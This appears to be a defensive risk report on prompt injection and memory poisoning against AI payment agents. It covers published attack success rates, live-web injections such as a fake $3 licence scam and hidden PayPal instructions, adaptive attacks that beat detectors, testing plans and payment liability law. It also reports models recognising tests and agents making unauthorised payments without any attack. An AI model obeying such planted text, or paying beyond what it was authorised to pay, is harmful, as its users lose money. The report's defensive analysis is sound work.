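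Test conditions also matter. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) re-examines an attack whose inventors claimed to have stored false notes in over 95% of attempts and reached their goal in over 70% on most datasets. According to the paper, they had tested it largely in idealised or controlled settings.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured every stage. The researchers planted text intended to create false memories in 15 kinds of document, including legal filings, computer code and financial transcripts, then asked assistants to process the documents. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false memories that were meant to change an agent's later actions.

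The researchers then began new conversations without the documents. Over the whole sequence, with a separate program managing the memory, the attacker's goal showed up in 41.0 to 73.9% of the conversational tests. When an agent used tools on a task related to the false memory, the figure was at most 66%. An automated search had revised the planted text until assistants stored it reliably, so a careless attacker would probably succeed less often.

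Yang and colleagues studied how long one planted text keeps causing harm. They added it to a single tool result in the first session, then had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna do series of ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office systems. Depending on which of five memory systems it used, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the series. When another model revised the text to suit each memory system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

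The attack is less effective when the memory already holds a lot of harmless material. In a further test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation and then mixed tasks from all four systems. With a memory system called Letta, the share of affected series fell to zero, from 51% in the earlier test with revised text, but with one called Memora it was still 45%. Larkfield would need to repeat the test on its own agent and records before using such results to choose a safe memory system.

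Removing planted text from memory is also harder than deleting a file. When an agent acts on a false note, it may record what it did as a new note, and Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. Deleting only the original leaves the copies in place. Larkfield could instead restore a version of the memory saved before the false text arrived, if it knows when that was. It could also run this agent with no memory between mornings, since the invoices, supplier records and list of past payments already contain what the job requires.

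### What researchers have found on live websites

Laboratory results don't show whether anyone is planting such text. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI", Google's model Gemini classified each match by purpose, and people checked the results. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens one such article with a notice asking AI agents not to follow its examples.

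Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, but Google found little sophistication and thought many were experiments by individual site owners. The number Google classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no count for either month, so the starting number could have been very small. The archive also leaves out most social media.

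*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive, which confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. The rate of eight in a million isn't an agent's chance of meeting an injection, because agents don't visit pages at random and an attacker can push a page up the search results for exactly the question an agent is likely to ask.

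The study also found that site operators had added 80.6% of the injections in the archive. Another 17.6% were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% came from comments and similar contributions. An agent can therefore learn little from a well-known domain name about who wrote a particular listing on the site.

Planted text can last a long time. Khodayari and colleagues took pages that contained injections in October 2025 and looked up older copies. They found injections in 93% of the copies from three months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier. These figures overstate how long a typical injection survives, because the sample excludes pages whose injections were gone by October 2025. When the researchers visited live pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements no longer appeared. Some sites may have removed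 them, and others may have hidden them from automated visitors.

The study groups injections into six categories by purpose, and none of them is payment fraud. The most common injection is an instruction to return random numbers, and only 13 injections tried to extract confidential information. In a summarising test, even small models given plain text followed the injections in only 8% of cases. But the researchers searched for 3,963 known English phrases and their variants, so they would have missed an ordinary-looking sentence about a supplier's new bank. They describe their count as a lower bound.

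Forcepoint found payment instructions hidden in web pages. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes a page with a hidden comment containing a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the payment. Another page used hidden metadata to direct agents to a donation link on Stripe, a payment processor. A $5,000 payment would equal Larkfield's entire daily cap, but the $2,000 limit on single payments would block it.

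Sewani concludes from the exact amount and steps that the author meant the PayPal instruction for immediate use. But a prankster could have written the same text, and Sewani reports no payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* repeats the conclusion without adding evidence of a payment. Forcepoint has a commercial interest in the threat, and the post ends with a statement that Forcepoint's customers are protected.

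It is also unclear how organised the people writing the injections are. Sewani takes the reuse of similar wording on several sites as a sign of shared tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but say their data don't show coordination. People can copy a phrase they have seen. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

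### A fake licence for three dollars

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a payment scam aimed at agents that help programmers. A website posed as the documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The scammer had filled the page with search terms so that an agent trying to install the library or solve a problem with it would find the site near the top of the results.

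According to the page, a certain error meant the user lacked a licence key, and a $3.00 developer licence would fix it. This claim appeared both in structured data, a machine-readable description that websites provide for search engines, and in a block of text positioned far outside the visible screen. The structured data included a Stripe payment link. The site also contained code for sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet address, and it displayed a fake key once the payment went through. Human visitors saw the same two ways to pay. Zscaler traced the site to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with ten projects that linked to similar pages.

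Buying the licence can look to an agent like a sensible step in the task, because the payment supposedly solves the user's problem. The page therefore doesn't need to include an instruction to abandon the user's request. The $3.00 payment would also pass both of Larkfield's caps, but a list of approved payees would stop it because the seller wouldn't be listed.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it on the site with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money, and Zscaler deliberately set no spending limit. Zscaler doesn't say how often it ran each model, so four out of 26 can't be read as the probability that an agent would pay.

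The site and its instructions are good evidence that someone is trying to take money from agents, but there is no evidence that any agent outside the test paid the requested sum. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts, and Zscaler suggests that the scammer may have used the address in earlier attacks. Zscaler reports no payments through the Stripe link. It also has a commercial interest in the threat, since it sells a product that detects it.

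Zscaler also examined a second site, which imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site told AI systems to treat the fake address as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the researchers gave them the real site for comparison. Without the real address, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it read it alongside other websites, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only the fake page.

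Larkfield's payment software also needs a genuine account number to compare with the one on an invoice. The inventory should identify one record of each supplier's bank details that neither outsiders nor the agent can change. Whoever maintains that record should confirm any change by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

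## Estimating how often an attack succeeds

Larkfield's expected-loss estimate assumed that one attack in twenty succeeds. Published success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the attacker and what the tester counts as success. The published tests also show what makes an attack more likely to succeed, which Larkfield can use to design a test of its own agent.

### What a success rate measures

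An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Some testers instead measure the share of scenarios lost, where a scenario pairs a task with an attacker's goal and is lost if any of a set number of attempts succeeds. A model that resists 98% of single attempts can lose far more than 2% of scenarios if the attacker gets 100 tries at each.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on the agent's tools. VentureBeat compares results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

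Testers of a payment agent can count every payment request the model writes, which measures the model, or only the payments that the software carries out, which measures the whole system. If planted text leads Larkfield's agent to request a $4,800 transfer to a thief, the model has failed, but the $2,000 cap stops the payment.

A static test replays a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker keeps revising the text to beat a particular defence. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded, and improved safeguards cut this to 1.4%. These are shares of individual attacks, so they don't give the chance that the model withstands all 100.

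### Results for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so a buyer should check the results for the kind of agent they plan to run.

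Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest agent-safety gains were in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browsing. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios.

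OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a Gray Swan test with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The attackers' goals included unauthorised payments. With safeguards on, attacks on Astra had an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The Gray Swan result is better evidence because OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test.

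Even results on Gray Swan's benchmark aren't directly comparable between developers. Anthropic's chart shows an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI reports 27.0%. The set of attacks, the safeguards or the model's settings may have differed. Earlier disclosures were even harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, in spring 2026 Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI published a single score for one kind, and Google published none.

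Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate, with Anthropic's models close behind. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the rates cover 15 attacks. Gray Swan works for developers, including Nvidia, but Nvidia's model had the worst result.

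| Model | Test | Attack success | Who ran it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | All injection tests in its system card | Similar to Opus 5 or lower | Reported by Anthropic | Off in agent tests |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts | Reported by Anthropic | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0 of 129 scenarios | Anthropic | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 8.5% within 15 attempts | Gray Swan with OpenAI | On |
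| GPT-6 Astra | Automated attacker | 0.21% of attacks | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 2.3% within 15 attacks | Gray Swan | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | 2.5% within 15 attacks | Gray Swan | Unclear |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan tracker | 94.3% within 15 attacks | Gray Swan | Unclear |

A low attack success rate on one benchmark doesn't mean that other attacks will fail. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, but it sells AI security services and so has a commercial interest in that finding.

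Newer models aren't necessarily safer either. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are users' own attempts to obtain forbidden help, so this finding isn't evidence about planted text. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any good test result less reassuring.

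### Tests involving purchases

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a test of shopping agents. It uses a working copy of an online shop, where the agent can search, compare products and place orders. Attackers can write only the reviews, ratings and product details that ordinary reviewers and sellers can write. The attackers' goals include making the agent buy something, change an order or reveal payment data.

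The researchers wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of four combinations of agent software and model, for 3,168 runs. In the indirect attacks, they planted text in the shop's content. They included results from direct attacks only for comparison, since those put the text in the user's request, which gives the attacker much more power.

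| Agent software and model | Indirect injection | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 41.67% | 79.01% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 85.80% |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 52.99% | 92.28% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 76.85% |

Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the success rate of indirect attacks by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. Larkfield therefore can't assume that a rate measured for a model in one agent holds in another.

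StakeBench counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action. GPT-5 judged this from the agent's actions and the final state of the shop, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 90.66% of the runs they checked. Like Zscaler's test with the fake licence, StakeBench used no real money. It also didn't test any separate defences, and its models date from 2025, so its attack success rates probably overstate the danger for a well-protected current agent.

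Its comparisons between attacks are more useful to Larkfield. Planted text promoting a product of the kind the user wanted succeeded in 71% of BrowserUse runs and 79% of NanoBrowser runs, compared with 31% and 28% for a product from another category. A false account number on an invoice the agent is supposed to pay is similarly closely related to the task.

Attacks on the user succeeded about half the time, but fewer than 19% of those runs seriously disrupted the user's own task. A customer could receive their order and not notice that the agent had also done something else. Larkfield might see that the agent had paid every invoice and miss one extra payment.

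Wang and colleagues also found that an agent can seem less vulnerable than it is because it sometimes fails to reach the planted text. In one set of purchase attacks on BrowserUse, 70.8% succeeded when the agent had to find the product first, compared with 97.2% when it started at the planted text. A more capable agent would get lost less often and so might encounter more attacks.

Images can carry an attack too. When the researchers added false promotional claims to the picture of one drinks pack, the agents chose that pack 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. A low customer rating reduced this to 23.33%. The experiment was small, but it matters for a company that receives scanned invoices, because a filter that checks only a file's text layer would miss words in the scan.

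Agents also make unauthorised payments without an attack. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar records. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, or 4.3% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so Larkfield shouldn't expect such a rate on routine invoices.

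### How adaptive attacks beat published defences

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on 97 tasks, including paying bills from a simulated bank account. Its fixed attacks were a useful early test, but developers have had two years to train models and filters on similar text. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness tests in general as saturated by OpenAI's latest models, meaning the models already score close to the maximum.

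Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used attackers who could adapt to test 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The attackers repeatedly generated text, scored the results and revised the most promising versions. The researchers automated this in several ways and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

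Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On AgentDojo, switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the success rate from about 1% to over 95% against two defences that use special instructions to keep the model on the user's task, and from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist injection. These figures aren't specific to the banking tasks.

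The study is a demanding test, because the researchers set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power and sometimes gave the attacker detailed feedback. A thief who uploads one forged invoice to Larkfield wouldn't have those advantages. But an attacker who knows which product Larkfield uses could buy it and practise on it.

Nasr and colleagues also tested four injection detectors, programs that try to recognise malicious text before the model acts on it. The attacks beat three detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score. One successful text presented deleting a file as a routine company rule about rescheduling meetings. A detector strict enough to block such text would also block many genuine office documents.

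A detector can still be worth having because it stops careless attackers. Suppose half the attackers who target Larkfield use familiar wording and the rest have practised against its detector. If the detector blocks 90% of the familiar attacks and none of the others, Larkfield's expected loss with the $5,000 daily cap falls from $750 to about $410 a year. The worst-case loss remains $15,000. If the detector also wrongly flags 2% of genuine invoices, someone has to check about ten of them a year.

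Among later defences, Opus 5's resistance to attacks in the browser comes closest to surviving an adaptive test. The 129 scenarios used to test it appear to come from a newer version of the test in which Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and human attackers may find what an automated one misses. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Opus 5's result is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't yet show that the model can withstand independent attackers who know the defence.

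### What happens over many attempts

Even a low success rate gives a persistent attacker a good chance. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.2% per attempt, that chance is still 18%. An attacker with Larkfield's upload link could add 100 files in an afternoon, and a file that the agent rereads every morning gives the attacker a new attempt each day.

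Real attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. From the 4.7% rate, the formula for independent attempts predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual rates were lower probably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, if attacks always succeeded in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would be 5% however many times the attacker tried.

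The formula can also underestimate the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. Once someone finds a text that works, it may work against every other company that uses the same agent. The average yearly loss for one company might stay the same, but an insurer covering many of them could face all the claims in the same week.

### Why zero successes isn't a guarantee

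If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a tester sees no successes in n attempts, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For more than a few dozen attempts, the bound is close to 3/n.

For the 129 browser scenarios in which Opus 5 had no failures, the upper bound is about 2.3% of scenarios. For the 200 failed coding attacks on Opus 4.6, it is 1.5% of attempts. Both calculations assume the tests are a random sample of what the agent will face, but attackers don't choose at random, so neither bound covers a new kind of attack.

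Suppose Larkfield runs 300 attacks on its agent and none succeeds. The upper bound on the success rate is then 1%, and at that rate an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is at most 5%, Larkfield would need to run about 5,800 attacks with no successes. Setting a spending cap takes much less work and limits the damage.

### Testing Larkfield's own agent

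Larkfield should test the agent it uses, with the same model, instructions, search tool, memory, filters and payment limits. A simulated bank can replace the real one if it applies the same rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends testing connectors, retrieval, uploads and browsing tools as well as the model, and logging every tool call and authorisation decision.

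The tester should plant text in the sources listed in Larkfield's inventory, using the same routes as an outsider: uploading a forged invoice through the public link, emailing the accounts inbox, filling in a support form and publishing a web page that the agent is likely to find. Pasting the attack into the chat would bypass the search tool and test direct injection instead. The tester should design each text to make the agent send money to the tester's simulated account.

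The attacks should include commands and ordinary-looking false data, such as a changed account number. Some should appear only in scanned images. When an attack fails, the tester should revise it and try again. At least some testers should be people. The tasks should look like the agent's normal work, since a model may behave more carefully than usual when a task looks like a test.

The tester should count the payments the simulated bank executes, as well as scheduled transfers and changes to supplier records. Counting refusals instead can mislead, because an agent that never opened the forged invoice has not resisted the attack, and an agent can refuse one suspicious request but still pay another. The tester should also run the same tasks without the planted text for comparison.

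Suppose Larkfield tries 60 planted texts and runs the agent five times with each.

| What happened | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| The planted text was in place | 300 |
| The agent read it | 240 |
| The agent requested a payment to the tester | 15 |
| The simulated bank executed the payment | 12 |

The $2,000 cap blocked the other three payments. Twelve of the 240 attacks that reached the agent succeeded, which is the 5% Larkfield had assumed. With so few successes, the real rate for attacks like these could plausibly be between 3% and 9%. At one attack a year and a loss of $15,000 per success, the expected loss would be between $450 and $1,350 a year. The true uncertainty is larger because five runs with the same text are not independent.

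Larkfield should also check which texts succeeded. If all 12 payments came from the same three texts, those texts worked in 12 of 15 runs, or 80%. A thief who found one of them would have little reason to try the other texts, so the 5% average would badly understate the risk. Larkfield should keep the successful texts and rerun them, along with new attacks written for the changed agent, whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool.

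## Choosing payment methods that can be reversed

Larkfield's worst-case loss is $15,000 if it can't recover any money that leaves the account. Whether it can depends on how the agent pays. A consumer can dispute a credit-card purchase weeks after the statement arrives, but a wire or a transfer of stablecoins (cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) is normally final within minutes.

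### When each kind of payment becomes final

The table gives the main US rules. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. In a bank debit, the payee pulls the money from the payer's account. Nacha writes the rules for the US network that carries these debits, including the deadlines for returning them.

| Method | When it becomes final | Who can seek its return | Deadline | Who bears the loss meanwhile |
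|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | It settles in a few days, but a dispute can reverse it months later | The cardholder, through the card issuer | Consumers: 60 days after the statement for a billing error; card networks often allow about 120 days | The issuer or merchant, since a consumer can withhold the disputed amount |
| Debit card | As for a credit card | The cardholder, through the bank | Consumers: 60 days after the statement | The consumer, usually for up to 10 business days, until the bank decides or gives provisional credit |
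| Bank debit | It settles in a day or two, but the payer's bank can return it | The payer, through the bank | Consumers: 60 days after settlement; businesses: two banking days | The payer, until the bank credits the account |
| Wire | When the recipient's bank accepts it, often within minutes | The payer's bank can ask; the recipient's bank can refuse | No general right of return | The payer |
| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds | As for a wire | No general right of return | The payer |
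| Stablecoin or other crypto | When the network confirms it, in seconds to about an hour | Only the recipient can send it back, though some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens | None | The payer |

Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* puts the typical limit on a consumer's loss from unauthorised payments at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards. The issuer refunds the rest and can often recover it from the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant can show that the customer authorised the payment. If a consumer doesn't report unauthorised debits within 60 days of the statement, the $500 limit can stop applying to later ones.

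Larkfield has fewer rights because it is a business. Regulation E doesn't cover its account. Regulation Z's $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use also applies to business credit cards, although a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms. The right to dispute charges for goods that never arrived applies only to consumers, so a business has to rely on its card contract and the network's rules.

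Wires and other commercial transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it. Article 4A also lets the recipient's bank rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people, so a transfer to "Dunmore Valves" with a thief's account number can go to the thief.

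Many US companies pay suppliers by bank transfer over the ACH network, which Nacha governs. These transfers take a day or two, and the payer's bank can attempt a reversal within five banking days if the amount or recipient was wrong. The attempt fails if the recipient has already emptied the account.

Paying by card would make the forged Dunmore invoice harder to use, because the thief would need an account that accepts cards. But if every supplier added a 3% surcharge, Larkfield would pay $17,280 a year to avoid an expected loss of $750 a year. Cards make more sense for occasional purchases from unfamiliar sellers.

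### Why a manipulated payment can count as authorised

Most of these refund rights apply to unauthorised payments, and a payment that an agent makes under an attacker's influence may not qualify. The US Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person who was given a card, password or other access device by the consumer, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission.

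Under the official commentary (reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*), the exclusion applies even when that person exceeds the authority given. For example, a woman who lends her brother a bank card to buy groceries is fully liable if he buys a television with it.

Suppose a customer gives an agent her banking password to pay an electricity bill, and planted text makes it send $500 to a thief. The thief wrote the text, but the agent initiated the transfer with the password she gave it. Her bank can argue that she is in the same position as the woman with the brother.

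She would have a stronger claim if the thief had tricked her into revealing the password and then made the transfer himself. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, someone who gives out account details because of fraud hasn't "furnished" an access device. The bank also can't increase her liability because she was careless. Nobody has settled whether tricking her agent into revealing the password counts as tricking her.

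It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers software. It refers to a person, which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. A court could decide that the agent's provider was the person with access, or that the customer made the payment herself using the agent as a tool. Either way, she would bear the loss. If it decided instead that the thief had initiated the payment through the agent, she could get a refund.

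According to Mondaq, a credit card payment is authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct made the authority look real to others, which arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. A consumer can still dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This may help with a bad purchase, but it's poorly suited to recovering money sent to a thief.

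Mondaq considers the division of losses between customers and banks largely settled in the banks' favour. The commentary supports that view, but its examples are relatives and co-workers. Other sources are less certain. The Consumer Bankers Association, in a paper on agent payments, says it is uncertain how existing consumer rules apply, even though the banks it represents would benefit from a clear rule against the customer. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that financial lawyers expect litigation. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that a US Treasury nominee declined to take a position when a senator asked her in November 2026 who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer.

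Some banks are trying to make customers liable by contract for what their AI agents do. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan Chase's new terms, effective from January 2027, provide that a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Citigroup and Charles Schwab block outside agents from moving money. Wells Fargo allows them to, but its terms of November 2026 treat every transaction they initiate as the customer's own. The bank's own notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, says only that it may treat such requests that way. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that such warnings don't automatically override federal consumer protection, and Regulation E's parent statute bars consumers from waiving their rights under it.

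Larkfield can't use that argument, because its agent has Larkfield's real credentials and so passes the bank's security procedure. Under Article 4A, a company can still recover its money if it proves that the unauthorised order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or anyone who gained access through a source it controlled. Larkfield would find that hard to prove after a forged invoice arrived through its own shared drive.

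### Refunds in the UK and the European Union

Under UK law, a bank normally has to refund a consumer for an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, provided the consumer reports it promptly and within 13 months. Separate rules, in force since 7 October 2024, require banks to reimburse victims whom a fraudster tricked into authorising a payment.

Those rules cover domestic transfers through Faster Payments, the UK's instant system, and CHAPS, which handles large payments. The reimbursement limit was £85,000 per claim when the rules took effect. The victim has 13 months to claim, and the sending bank normally has to pay within five business days, though it can pause that deadline to investigate. It can deduct up to £100 and recover half the reimbursement from the recipient's bank. Consumers who were grossly negligent can lose the protection, unless they were vulnerable to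 the scam. The rules don't cover card payments, international transfers or crypto transfers.

Businesses with fewer than ten employees and small charities also qualify. Larger companies have no such right, so a UK version of Larkfield would probably have to rely on its bank's goodwill. Coverage is uncertain even for consumers, because the rules describe a fraudster who deceives the person making the payment, while planted text deceives the agent and its owner may never see it. No UK court or regulator has settled whether such a payment is a tricked payment, an unauthorised one or neither.

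EU law also requires a refund of unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day and gives consumers up to 13 months to report them. A bank's record that someone used the right password doesn't by itself prove that the customer authorised the payment. Businesses can agree to weaker terms, although some member states give very small firms the same protection as consumers. The current directive gives customers no general right to a refund for payments they were deceived into authorising. The incoming Payment Services Regulation extends refunds to some frauds in which the criminal impersonates the customer's bank, but a criminal who forges a supplier's invoice is impersonating the supplier instead.

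EU banks generally have to authenticate customers with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. In *Chargebacks*, Mekkaoui explains that this requirement moves liability for card fraud from the merchant to the issuer. The issuer then has little evidence against a customer who authenticated a purchase and later disputes it. Mekkaoui also questions how an issuer can verify a purchase that no human consciously made. If a customer authenticated once and her agent then made fifty purchases, a court would have to decide which of them she had consented to.

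Direct debits are easier to reverse in Europe. A consumer in the euro area can normally reclaim one within eight weeks without giving a reason, but the separate scheme for businesses offers no such refund. Banks in the euro area must also compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer, which could expose a forged Dunmore invoice. But the check only produces a warning, and a business that sends payments in batches can opt out of it.

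### What card companies promise for agent purchases

American Express has gone furthest in promising to cover agents' mistakes. In April 2026 it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection for US cardholders. Under the terms in the company's *The next generation of commerce*, customers can claim the full price and other reasonable charges if an agent's purchase differs from what they approved. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it the customer's authenticated instructions, and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible.

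The terms allow American Express to reject claims based on subjective wishes, such as a request for the "best" product. Suppose a customer approves one pack of printer paper for no more than $60. If the agent buys headphones for $300, the protection should apply. But if a planted review makes the agent choose bad paper for $58, the purchase matches the approved instructions, so the customer has no claim.

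An attack may also fall outside the protection. American Express told Musat (2026, *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*) that it would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud instead of agent error. The company hasn't said whether an agent that obeys planted text counts as compromised or mistaken. If the purchase counts as fraud, the customer may again have to show that the agent lacked authority.

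Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider currently offering this protection, but the company's page still introduces it with the words "in the future". The protection also depends on a system for recording the customer's instructions, which American Express published in October. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the system had no live integrations at the time. A buyer shouldn't count on the protection until the company publishes its full terms and a list of registered agents.

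Visa and Mastercard have concentrated on controls and evidence. Mondaq reports that Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect it and keep records. Compliance may protect a provider from Visa's penalties, but it doesn't stop customers from suing. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a record of the cardholder's instructions and the agent's purchase, which the parties can use in a dispute. Mastercard's separate service for automated payments offers spending limits and what Mastercard calls guaranteed settlement, which assures the seller of payment but doesn't give the buyer a right to a refund. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* concludes that liability remains largely unresolved for disputes beyond straightforward fraud.

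### What a signed record can prove

Someone who disputes an agent's purchase needs evidence of what the agent had permission to buy. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is designed to provide this evidence through digitally signed mandates.

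A valid signature is good evidence that the holder of a specific key approved the terms and that nobody has changed them since. The records can also show what information each participant received. A merchant could use them to prove that it charged $58 for the paper in the approved order, and a customer could prove that a $300 charge exceeded the signed limit.

The records can't prove that the terms matched what the customer meant. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, the shop has an order from the user's account, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task. An access token that the user approved weeks earlier may still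 permit a purchase.

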